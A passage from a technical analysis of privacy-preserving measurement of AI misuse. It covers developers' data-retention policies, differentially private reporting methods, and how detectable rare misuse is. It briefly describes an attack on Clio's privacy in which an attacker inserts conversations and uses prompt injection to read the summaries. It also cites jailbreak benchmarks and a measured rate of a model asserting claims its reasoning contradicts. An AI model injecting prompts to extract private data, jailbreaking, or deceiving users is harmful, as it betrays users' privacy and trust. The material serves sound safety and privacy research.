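Anthropic commissioned an outside privacy audit as part of the pilot. The audit reported that its testers could not identify any users or find a violation of the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can do. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who can both insert conversations and see the results. The pilot makes such an attacker more plausible because a researcher or an acquaintance may know a study's design in advance, and Anthropic plans to admit more researchers.

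The audit and the attack are compatible because the auditors and the academics made different assumptions. In a dataset of millions of conversations, an attack on any one person probably has a small chance of success today, but nobody can state an upper limit on that chance, and prompt injections may improve. The risk is largely confined to summaries that outsiders can see. If only a few safety staff can read them, an attacker learns nothing by inserting messages, so restricting access provides most of the protection that noise would otherwise provide.

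### The dispute over zero data retention

Clio can only analyze conversations that Anthropic holds. Some business customers had zero data retention (ZDR), meaning Anthropic did not keep their prompts or responses after processing them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under the policy in *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The policy now also covers later models in the same class, including Fable 5.2. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

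Anthropic's reason for retention was that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, the company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", even though it expected the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI did not follow. On August 19, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed that the most serious risks may become visible only over several interactions, but it proposed to have software look for them in text that its staff cannot read. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a technology consultancy, summarizes the implementation guide:

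1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further review, or a sampling policy selects one.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record.
3. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert.

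OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who disagrees can look up the conversations and share them in an appeal. The system is for eligible business and API customers, so it does not change how OpenAI handles ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and for the reports that US law requires.

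Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on automated signals but disagreed about evidence (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). In Gogia's view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI preferred to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia added that no system can detect behavior over time without storing some information from one occasion to the next.

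On September 1, Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that also lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic had designed it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, many of which must follow strict rules about who may see legal or financial documents. The company no longer insisted on holding the data itself, but it still maintained that someone has to store the data long enough to connect events across time and accounts.

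Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. They send their findings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Pogorelec reports that each finding is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.

Both systems have since reached customers. According to Convective, OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22. Its promised technical white paper also appears to be out, because by late November OpenAI's guide to its data controls referred customers to an appendix of it. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's system is in public beta on its own platform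 and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come.

In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use its Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications. It can withdraw this option, and its real-time classifiers still check every request. But the company evidently decided it could do without retention for these customers for a few months, which weakens its earlier claim that retention was essential.

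| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | Customer's cloud storage | No conversation text |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's cloud storage | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Category and severity, plus text if the law requires human review |
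| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | Text that classifiers flag |

The last arrangement is some of the best evidence that investigators need content, because even OpenAI, which promoted alerts without content, does not want to rely on them in the worst cases. The company reserves the right to impose the arrangement on specific customers, after written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged conversations.

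Both designs have a weakness when the customer is misusing the model. If the only finding goes to the customer, a front company set up by attackers would be warned that it had been detected. OpenAI can act on its own alert, but it cannot read the conversations to tell an attacker from a security firm testing a client's defenses. Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges such systems face in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

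### What the alerts could count

The retention dispute was about examining flagged requests rather than counting them. Anthropic says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A developer with such results can count the requests flagged in each category without storing any prompts. Retaining the conversations also lets the developer find out what the flagged requests have in common and whether the classifiers were right.

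OpenAI could likewise count its alerts exactly by category, severity and customer. That count would differ from prevalence in two ways. First, the unit is unclear, because one alert may cover dozens of interactions and one customer may be a company whose app has a million users. Second, the count would leave out any misuse the classifiers miss.

The sampling policy could help with the second problem if it selects interactions at random and at a known rate. Suppose customers send a million requests, the classifiers refer 5,000 of them, and automated review confirms 3,000 as fraud. The system also samples 1% of the other 995,000, and review finds 20 cases of fraud among them. Each represents about 100 cases, so the classifiers missed about 2,000, and the estimated total is about 5,000, with a standard error of about 450. Adding up the alerts would give only 3,020. To correct for this, OpenAI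 would have to record whether each alert came from a referral or from the sample. Any mistakes in the automated review would also carry over into the estimate.

OpenAI describes the alert as a "narrowly defined signal" and doesn't mention adding noise. The company uses alerts to decide whether to act against a customer, and a randomized alert would be weak grounds for doing so. But an exact alert gives the customer no deniability.

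OpenAI could keep the exact alerts for enforcement and add central noise to any totals it publishes. But it would have to decide whether the noise should hide a single alert or a customer's whole contribution. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 is enough to hide the category of a single alert at ε = 1. If one customer can generate up to 1,000 alerts, hiding that customer's whole contribution raises the standard deviation to about 2,800, which would make a total of 5,000 nearly useless. Counting at most ten alerts per customer would reduce the standard deviation to 28 but would undercount the heaviest misusers.

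Misuse would be harder to count under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The findings go to customers, and for Amazon Bedrock and deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment, so Anthropic would have to ask customers or cloud providers for totals. If each of 1,000 customers sent one subset selection report on a list of 20 categories at ε = 1, the standard error for a rare category would be nearly 6 percentage points. With secure aggregation between two servers at the same ε, the standard error would be about 4 customers, or 0.4 percentage points.

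## Does the number of categories limit accuracy?

With k-ary randomized response, every category added to the list makes all the estimates noisier. With subset selection at ε = 1, extending the list beyond ten categories raises the standard error for a rare category by at most about 14%, however long the list gets. A longer list still makes each estimate less accurate relative to the rate it measures, because the same misuse is divided among more categories and the noise does not shrink with the rates.

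### How long real lists are

Most published lists of AI harms have between 10 and 20 categories. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots' replies on 12 hazards, including hate, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 default categories for Llama Guard 4, a classifier that screens prompts and replies. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists 13 for a smaller model that can run on devices such as phones, and *OpenAI Moderation* lists 13 for OpenAI's moderation classifier. Sheahan and Carroll list 19 categories, but only 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as extremism. The other eight are faults of the model, such as lying about tools.

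Rules for users can be much more detailed. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 88 items in 15 groups of universal prohibitions. Jailbreaking is part of one item, under abuse of the platform. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared five companies and found the prohibited-use policies of Google, DeepSeek and xAI much shorter and broader. Companies would therefore have to agree on a common list before comparing their misuse rates.

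The longest list here comes from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which identified 314 types of risk in company policies and in rules from the European Union, the United States and China. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark built on this list, describes the list's four levels, which have 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

Recording the jailbreak technique as well as the hazard multiplies the number of categories. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied 12 attacks to prompts from 11 of the AILuminate hazards. They treat attacks and hazards as independent, since someone can use the same role-play trick to ask about weapons or about fraud. Covering every combination would take 132 categories, plus 11 for harmful requests without a jailbreak.

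### The noise in each estimate

The table gives the standard error for a rare category, in percentage points, with a million reports at ε = 1. The number of categories includes "none".

| List | Categories | k-ary randomized response | Subset selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question | 2 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| AILuminate | 13 | 0.216 | 0.175 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 15 | 0.231 | 0.175 |
| The example used so far | 20 | 0.265 | 0.180 |
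| Items in Anthropic's policy | 89 | 0.551 | 0.189 |
| AIR 2024, finest level | 315 | 1.034 | 0.191 |

The number of categories affects the two methods differently because a k-ary randomized response report always names one category, while a subset selection report names more as the list grows. With k-ary randomized response and 20 categories, a device whose true label is "fraud" is 7.9 percentage points more likely to report fraud than a device with a different label. With 315 categories, the gap is only 0.54 points. With subset selection, each device sends 5 categories out of 20 or 85 out of 315, roughly a quarter of the list in both cases. The gap is 23.7 points with 20 categories and 23.2 with 315, so the estimates are almost equally precise. The standard error for subset selection stays below about 0.192 points however long the list is.

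At ε = 4, the choice of method matters less. K-ary randomized response is optimal for 20 categories, with a standard error of 0.016 points. With 315 categories, its standard error is 0.036 points, compared with 0.026 for subset selection. Ye and Barg proved that subset selection halves the expected squared error of earlier methods, but their proof requires ε above 3.8 and more than 9e^ε categories, which means at least 492 at ε = 4.

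For measuring misuse, k-ary randomized response is useful on longer lists than Pan's threshold of e^ε + 1 suggests. Pan minimized the total squared error over all categories, and a very common category such as "none" adds a good deal to that total. If only the rare categories matter, k-ary randomized response is the better choice under the variance formula up to 2e^ε + 1 categories, which is 6 at ε = 1 and 110 at ε = 4. The gain is small, though. With 89 categories at ε = 4, it lowers the standard error by about 6%.

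### Dividing the same misuse more finely

Suppose a share m of users misuse an assistant, and the developer divides them equally among k kinds of misuse. Each kind then has a rate of m/k. The standard error is about c/√n, where c is at most 1.92 with subset selection at ε = 1. For the standard error to be a fraction r of the rate, the developer needs

n = (ck/(rm))²

reports. Since c hardly changes on long lists, twice as many categories require about four times as many reports.

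The next table applies this to a total misuse rate of 1%, split equally among either 10 or 100 categories, with "none" as an additional label. The target is a standard error equal to 20% of each category's rate. The figures for ε = 4 are based on k-ary randomized response.

| | 10 categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each category | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Standard error with 100 million reports, ε = 1 | 0.017 points | 0.019 points |
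| The same error as a share of the rate | 17% | 190% |
| Reports needed for the target, ε = 1 | 72 million | 9 billion |
| Reports needed for the target, ε = 4 | 560,000 | 134 million |
| True labels needed, from a random sample | 25,000 | 250,000 |

At ε = 1, the developer could measure ten kinds of misuse with a large user base, but measuring a hundred would take more reports than there are people on Earth. The number of reports needed grows with k², where k is the number of kinds, because every user's report adds noise, including reports from the 99% with no misuse to report. A random sample of true labels only has to grow in proportion to k. It needs about 25 cases of each kind, and cases of each kind become ten times rarer when there are ten times as many kinds.

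Real misuse would not be spread so evenly. The failure rates that Sheahan and Carroll measured for OpenAI's models spanned four orders of magnitude, and rates of misuse may vary just as widely. If one of the 100 categories accounted for half of all misuse, its rate would be 0.5%, and 100 million reports would estimate it with a standard error of about 4% of that rate. Most of the other 99 categories would be indistinguishable from noise. A long list therefore does little harm to estimates for common kinds of misuse, but the estimates for most of its categories may be unusable.

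Total error across the list also grows with the number of categories. *Optimal Compression of Locally Differentially Private Mechanisms* shows that, for a fixed ε, the total squared error of subset selection grows in proportion to the number of categories once the list is long. With a million reports at ε = 1, Pan's formulas give absolute errors that add up to about 2.9 percentage points across 20 categories and 48 points across 314. If total misuse is 1%, a chart of all 314 estimates would be almost entirely noise.

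The largest single error grows much more slowly, roughly with √(log k). With a million reports at ε = 1, it is typically about 0.38 percentage points among 20 categories and 0.58 among 314. A developer who scans the results for the highest figure could easily pick a category with no cases. For one category chosen in advance, chance error stays within two standard errors 95% of the time. To be equally sure about every category at once, the developer has to allow three standard errors with 20 categories and 3.8 with 314.

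### Merging categories

The simplest remedy is to use fewer categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for ordinary processors that groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. Merging also makes the noise smaller relative to the rate, because a merged category has a higher rate and about the same standard error.

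The developer has to merge the categories before collecting reports. Suppose 100 million devices report at ε = 1 from the list of 100 kinds of misuse, and the developer later adds up the estimates for ten related kinds. The total has a standard error of 0.057 percentage points, because the ten errors only partly cancel. If the devices had used a list of ten categories, with one covering those ten kinds and nine covering the other 90, the standard error would have been 0.017 percentage points. Adding up the estimates afterwards takes about 11 times as many reports for the same precision.

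The overall misuse rate is easier to recover from a fine list, because the developer can subtract the estimate for "none" from 100%. In this example, this estimate would have a standard error of 0.021 percentage points. A yes/no question about misuse of any kind would reduce the error to 0.0096 points, and would need a fifth as many reports for the same precision.

Merging also hides changes within a category. Llama Guard's "non-violent crimes" category includes scams, burglary, drug trafficking, unlicensed firearms and malware. If requests for scams rose while requests for malware fell, the combined rate might not change. A developer who wanted different safeguards for scams and malware would need separate categories, even though this would make the estimates noisier.

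### Asking in stages or asking different users

A hierarchy of categories seems to avoid this choice. *AILuminate* (2025) groups its 12 hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual, and AIR 2024 has four levels. A developer could track AIR's 16 broader categories and collect finer detail only when one of them becomes more common.

If the developer wants both levels, each device could report a broad label and a fine one. To keep the combined guarantee at ε = 1, the device would have to send each label at ε = 0.5, which multiplies the variance by more than four. It is better to have half the devices report the broad label and the other half the fine one, all at ε = 1, because this only doubles the variance.

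When the questions are asked one after the other, the second can cover fewer kinds of misuse, but this reduces the error only slightly. Asking all 100 million devices about ten kinds, with everything else counted as "none", gives a standard error of 0.017 percentage points, compared with 0.019 for all 100 kinds.

The developer also cannot direct the second question only to people who misused the assistant, because the noise hides who they are. Suppose 1% of devices have a true "yes" to a first question about misuse, and the developer sends the second question to every device that reported "yes" at ε = 1. Those devices make up 27% of the total, and only 2.7% of them have any misuse to report. Answering both questions would also bring these users' total privacy loss to ε = 2. Asking everyone a single question at ε = 2 would estimate each of the 100 kinds more precisely.

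The developer could instead divide the list among users. Each device would be randomly assigned one of ten groups of ten categories and report a category from that group or "none of these". The shorter list reduces the noise slightly, but each estimate uses only a tenth of the reports. With 100 million devices at ε = 1, the standard error rises from 0.019 to 0.054 points, so the developer would need eight times as many devices to make up the difference. Even with k-ary randomized response, which loses the most accuracy on long lists, splitting the list makes the estimates slightly worse. The main advantage of splitting the list is that a report from a device in the fraud group reveals nothing about whether its user asked about weapons, except through any correlation between the two categories.

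### Conversations with several labels

The analysis so far assumes that each device has exactly one true label. Some category lists are designed to allow only one label. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an attempt to make the hazard categories mutually exclusive, and MLCommons (2026) assigns each jailbreak attempt to exactly one category. But the classifiers that would run on devices often give several labels. Llama Guard can mark one message as both a violent and a non-violent crime, and OpenAI's moderation classifier scores its 13 categories separately. If the developer counts activity by the week, each of a user's conversations may also have a different label.

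Reporting only the most serious label adds no noise, but it undercounts lower-ranked labels. If most people who ask for malware also attempt a jailbreak, and malware ranks higher, the measured jailbreak rate will be far too low.

A fairer method allows each device up to two labels. The device puts them in two slots, fills any empty slot with "none", picks a slot at random and reports its content through subset selection. The server doubles each category's estimate because each label had only a one-in-two chance of being picked. Doubling the estimate also doubles its standard error, so the developer needs four times as many reports for the same accuracy. The method also loses any third label.

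Alternatively, each device could answer a yes/no question about one randomly chosen category, which works however many labels a device has. For 13 categories, a million devices and ε = 1, the standard error is about 0.35 points, the same as with two slots and about twice the error when every device has one label. For 100 categories, the standard error is 0.96 points with the yes/no method and 0.38 with two slots. The yes/no method suits lists of about 13 categories or fewer, and two slots suit longer lists unless many users have three or more labels.

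Combined labels record which attack was used to pursue each hazard. Pairing each of AILuminate's 12 hazards with one of Maple and colleagues' 12 attacks, or with no attack, makes 156 combinations, and a label for no hazard brings the total to 157. With a million reports at ε = 1, the estimate for each combination has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. But to get the total for one hazard, the developer has to add up 13 estimates, which raises the standard error to about 0.66 points. It would be 0.17 points if the labels covered only hazards.

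If the developer needs only separate totals, half the devices can report the hazard and the other half the attack. The standard error is then about 0.25 points for each total. But the developer can't tell from these totals which attacks people use for which purposes. Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks were among the most effective, and that unsafe replies increased most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, so a developer might want to know how often people use role-play to ask about weapons. A yes/no question about that one combination would have a standard error of 0.096 points, half that of the combined list.

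### Misuse that is missing from the list

Any fixed list of categories will become outdated. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* predicted frequent updates to its hazards, and MLCommons plans to revise its jailbreak categories as new strategies appear. Anthropic's policy now prohibits sustained cruelty toward its models, which few older lists would include. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes changes that took effect on November 20. Security tests have the same limitation. Maple and colleagues used only known types of jailbreak, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges its minimum standard for safeguards leaves out some jailbreak methods and areas of harm.

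When a new jailbreak spreads, a classifier without a category for it will label it "none" or choose the nearest match. Adding an "other" category barely increases the noise, since it adds only one entry to the list. It helps only if the classifier can flag an attempt as misuse without identifying its type, and the new jailbreak is common enough to stand out from everything else in that category.

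The developer can also reserve empty places on the list for categories it adds later. Pan notes that extending a list has a negligible effect on precision. Adding five empty places to a list of 20 raises the standard error at ε = 1 from 0.180 to 0.182 points for a million reports. When the developer identifies a new jailbreak, it can assign one of these places to it without changing the randomizer. The classifier still needs an update, but the update may be short, because Meta lets developers rewrite Llama Guard's categories as text in the prompt. Places that are still empty can serve as a check. No device should have an empty place as its true label, so an estimate far from zero would suggest faulty software or false reports.

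The new category will have no history, however. A safety team that holds last month's conversations can classify them again, but a noisy report contains only a label from the old list. If the new category takes cases that devices used to count as fraud, the measured fraud rate will fall on the day of the update even though nobody's behavior changed. To measure this break, the developer could have half the devices use the old list and half the new one for a few weeks, which raises the standard errors by about 41% during those weeks.

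Devices could also report a noisy hash of the prompt, so the developer would not need a list when collecting the reports. With a million reports at ε = 1, the standard error for any one text would still be only about 0.19 points. But if the developer searched a billion possible texts for the most common ones, the largest chance error among them would typically be about 1.2 points. To stand out, a new jailbreak would have to appear on well over 1% of devices in nearly identical wording, since even a small change to the prompt would produce a different hash.

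## Can noisy reports show rare misuse?

With subset selection, the length of the list hardly affects the error for a rare category. The category's rate matters much more, because the noise stays the same size however rare the misuse is. If one user in 10,000 engages in a type of misuse, a billion reports are too few to detect it reliably at ε = 1, but a hundred million are enough at ε = 4.

Whether that is good enough depends on how common misuse is. Developers have published few figures, and most of them are not about misuse.

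### Published rates

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade single replies from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, dated March 12 to 26, 2026. The most common of the 20 problems they tracked was presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise, at 0.32% of replies. Harmful content was rarer. Disallowed sexual content appeared in 0.11% of replies, harassment in 0.063%, hate in 0.039% and extremist content in 0.0046%. The model complied with requests about violent wrongdoing in 0.016% of replies and about non-violent wrongdoing in 0.011%.

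These are rates of harmful responses, so they exclude requests that the model refuses. The sample also left out Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse ChatGPT may be more likely to choose one of these options, in which case the rates for all traffic would be higher.

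Anthropic studied a different problem, which it calls disempowerment, in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt values that are not their own, or act against their own values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Milder cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The users were mostly seeking advice on personal matters, so the study measures a risk to vulnerable users, not how many people want to harm others.

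The weekly figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 also concern vulnerable users. Besides the estimates for psychosis and suicide, OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The newsletter Platformer calculated that even the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to 560,000 people, given more than 800 million weekly users.

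In these three cases, the share of users is between three and seven times the share of messages. If a share r of conversations is harmful and the average user holds m conversations a week, the share of users with at least one harmful conversation can be as high as m × r, which happens when every harmful conversation comes from a different person. For example, if 0.01% of conversations are harmful and the average user holds 20, up to 0.2% of users could be involved, or far fewer if a handful of heavy users are responsible. Converting the rates for replies into rates for users therefore requires knowing how harmful conversations are distributed among users.

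Of the published sources, only *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) asked users whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analyzed the answers of 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of the 834 people in the published breakdown, 13.7% said they had tried this once and 14.0% several times.

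Not all of these 28% are misusers. Grosse and Ebert count any attempt to overcome a refusal as a jailbreak. Curiosity about the chatbot's limits, entertainment and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The figure also covers all the attempts people remembered making up to mid-2024, so it is not comparable with a weekly rate.

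### The smallest detectable rates

The table below shows the standard error for a rare category in a list of 20, using subset selection at ε = 1 and k-ary randomized response at ε = 4. A rate counts as detectable if it is at least three standard errors above zero, the margin a developer needs when checking all 20 categories at once.

| Reports | Standard error, ε = 1 | Smallest detectable rate, ε = 1 | Standard error, ε = 4 | Smallest detectable rate, ε = 4 |
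|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.18 points | 0.54% | 0.016 points | 0.048% |
| 100 million | 0.018 points | 0.054% | 0.0016 points | 0.0048% |
| 1 billion | 0.0057 points | 0.017% | 0.0005 points | 0.0015% |

These limits are slightly optimistic. When the true rate is exactly three standard errors above zero, the estimate falls below that threshold half the time. To detect the same rate about 98% of the time, a developer needs 2.8 times as many reports, which puts the rate five standard errors above zero.

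The categories that Williams and colleagues track include 11 kinds of harmful content. Suppose each device reported on one randomly chosen reply. At ε = 1, a million reports would detect none of the 11, a hundred million would detect two (sexual content and harassment), and a billion would detect four. At ε = 4, a million reports would detect two, a hundred million would detect all but extremism and self-harm, and about 170 million would detect all 11.

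The next table gives the number of reports needed to put some of the published rates three standard errors above zero. It treats each rate as if it were the rate of one category on the list, whatever its original unit.

| Measure | Source | Rate | Reports needed, ε = 1 | Reports needed, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible suicidal planning or intent, per week | OpenAI | 0.15% | 13 million | 100,000 |
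| Replies with disallowed sexual content | Williams and colleagues | 0.11% | 24 million | 190,000 |
| Conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs | Anthropic | 0.077% | 49 million | 380,000 |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, per week | OpenAI | 0.07% | 59 million | 460,000 |
| Replies with hate | Williams and colleagues | 0.039% | 190 million | 1.5 million |
| Conversations with severe potential for distorted actions | Anthropic | 0.017% | 1 billion | 8.2 million |
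| Replies that help with violent wrongdoing | Williams and colleagues | 0.016% | 1.1 billion | 9 million |
| Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.01% | 2.9 billion | 23 million |
| Replies with extremist content | Williams and colleagues | 0.0046% | 14 billion | 110 million |

In the two rows for psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages, so detecting the share of users takes about 1/49 as many reports. A developer looking for rare misuse should therefore usually count users, with one report per user in each period.

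Jailbreak attempts may be common enough to measure with a modest number of reports. If the people in the UK survey who had tried a jailbreak once did so within one year, and those who had tried several times did so in four different weeks of that year, then about 1.3% of weekly users would attempt one in any given week. A million reports at ε = 1 would be enough to detect that rate easily. The 1.3% estimate is rough, and many of these attempts would be harmless.

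Some of the most serious misuse is rarer than anything in the table. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. This count doesn't show how many users were involved. If each report concerned a different user, there would be about 4,900 such users a week, or 0.0006% of 800 million. Even a billion noisy reports at ε = 4 would not be enough to distinguish that rate from zero.

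### Why false signals swamp rare true ones

Users can plausibly deny a report that suggests misuse only if harmless users often send the same report. Under LDP, if someone with the label "weapons" sends a particular report with some probability, every other user must send it with at least 1/e^ε times that probability, which is 37% of it at ε = 1 and 1.8% of it at ε = 4. This bound follows from the definition of LDP, so it applies to every oracle.

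Suppose a billion devices use subset selection at ε = 1, and 100,000 of them (0.01%) have the true label "weapons". About 47,500 of those 100,000 include "weapons" in their reports, and so do about 238 million of the others. If those 100,000 had a different true label, about 23,800 of them would still include "weapons" by chance, so the misuse adds only about 23,700 mentions. The total number of mentions varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13,500, so on average the developer's count would be less than two standard deviations above the count expected with no misuse.

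A random sample of true labels does not have this problem, because harmless conversations produce no false signals. If the true rate π is small, a sample of m labels has a variance of about π/m. With n noisy reports at ε = 1, the variance is about 3.2/n. Setting the two equal gives

m = nπ/3.2.

A billion reports on a category with a rate of 0.01% therefore give an estimate as precise as one from a sample of about 31,000 conversations, which would contain only about three cases. At ε = 4, the same billion reports give an estimate as precise as one from a sample of about 4 million conversations.

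The gap widens as misuse becomes rarer or is divided into finer categories. In the GPT-5.4 data, the rate of violent wrongdoing was 0.016%, or about 111 cases in 700,000 replies. To estimate that rate equally well from noisy reports, OpenAI would need about 14 billion reports at ε = 1 or 110 million at ε = 4.

Sampling also has a drawback, because someone or something has to read the conversations. A developer that holds no prompts could ask for volunteers, but people who misuse the assistant are less likely to volunteer. Suppose the true rate is 0.05% and volunteers misuse the assistant half as often as everyone else. The estimate would be about 0.025 percentage points too low, however many conversations the developer collected. An estimate from a billion noisy reports at ε = 1 would have a standard error of 0.0057 points, so it would be better if the users who sent the reports were more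 representative than the volunteers. At a true rate of 0.01%, the volunteer sample's bias would be only 0.005 points, and the noisy reports would lose that advantage.

Sheahan and Carroll used another kind of sample, 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. In a sample of that size, one bad reply corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and a true rate of 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With noisy reports, it would take about 32 billion reports at ε = 1, or 250 million at ε = 4, to put a rate of 0.003% three standard errors above zero.

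But 5% of the WildChat estimates differed from the rates in live use by more than a factor of about 11. Errors were much larger for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, which are scarce in the old chats. Still, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 11 is more informative than a count too noisy to distinguish the category from zero. Outside researchers who want to know whether a model sometimes gives a certain harmful reply would therefore learn more from 100,000 public chats than from 100 million reports at ε = 1.

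### A larger ε

The simplest remedy is to add less noise by raising ε. With a hundred million reports, the smallest detectable rate falls from 0.054% at ε = 1 to 0.022% at ε = 2 and 0.0048% at ε = 4. It falls this far because an estimate at ε = 4 needs only about 1/128 as many reports as an equally precise one at ε = 1.

A larger ε is somewhat easier to defend when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, where the rate of fraud was 2%, about half of the reports naming fraud were true at ε = 4. If only 0.01% of users have the label "weapons", about 0.5% of the reports naming weapons are true at the same ε. If a thief stole all the reports and listed the users reported for weapons, almost everyone on the list would be harmless.

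This does not protect someone who is already under suspicion, because one report at ε = 4 can raise a suspicion from 10% to 86%. People who are already suspected are often the ones with the most to fear from a record of misuse. Shuffling the reports would help protect them, as long as the shuffler did not fail.

### Longer periods

A developer could also pool reports over time. If a hundred million devices each send a report at ε = 1 every week for a year, the developer receives 5.2 billion reports. The standard error of the average weekly rate falls from 0.018 to 0.0025 percentage points, and the smallest detectable rate falls to 0.0075%.

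Most of that gain comes from asking the same people again, which weakens their privacy protection each time. If each device may send only one report a year, pooling doesn't help, because the developer receives a hundred million reports whether they arrive in one week or in 52 weekly batches.

It is more efficient for each device to keep its labels for a year and then send a single noisy report on whether any misuse occurred. Suppose 0.01% of users ask about weapons each week. If they are different people every week, 0.52% of users will have asked by the end of the year, and with a hundred million reports at ε = 1, this rate would be 29 standard errors above zero. If the same people ask every week, the yearly rate is still 0.01%, which would be too low to detect from the reports. The benefit of pooling on the device therefore depends on how many people misuse the assistant only occasionally.

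If each device reports only once a year, it has to store a sensitive record for months, and a thief or a family member might find it. More users will also have several labels to fit into one report, and the developer will learn nothing about a new kind of misuse until the year is over.

An average over a long period can also hide real changes. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for OpenAI's models and found that the rate for a typical category varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so the variation does not necessarily come from users.

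### Tracking only large changes

A developer that cannot measure a low rate may also miss sudden increases in it, because a comparison between two periods contains the noise from both. Its standard error is about 41% larger than that of a single estimate. With a hundred million reports in each period at ε = 1, a change must be at least 0.076 percentage points to equal three standard errors. A developer could therefore detect a doubling only if the original rate was at least 0.076%, and a tenfold increase only if it was at least 0.0085%. At ε = 4, the smallest detectable change is 0.0067 percentage points.

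In OpenAI's data, the share of replies with extremist content rose from 0.0008% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0046% for GPT-5.4. The share grew more than fivefold, but by only 0.0038 percentage points. Detecting that change would take about 40 billion noisy reports for each model at ε = 1, or 315 million at ε = 4. The share of replies with hate grew only 2.2-fold, from 0.018% to 0.039%. Because this increase was larger in percentage points, detecting it would take fewer reports, about 1.3 billion for each model at ε = 1, or 10 million at ε = 4.

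Noisy reports could therefore be used to detect misuse that spreads widely. If use of a new jailbreak rose from almost no users to 0.1% of users in a week, a hundred million reports at ε = 1 would probably show the rise, provided the list had a category for that jailbreak. But the reports would miss a tenfold increase in a small group of attackers.

### Protecting only the sensitive answers

Ordinary LDP protects "none" as strictly as "weapons", although few people would mind revealing that they did nothing wrong. Murakami and Kawamoto (2018), in *Utility-Optimized Local Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Distribution Estimation*, proposed a weaker guarantee that takes advantage of this difference. They divide the possible labels into sensitive and non-sensitive ones, and the possible reports into two groups:

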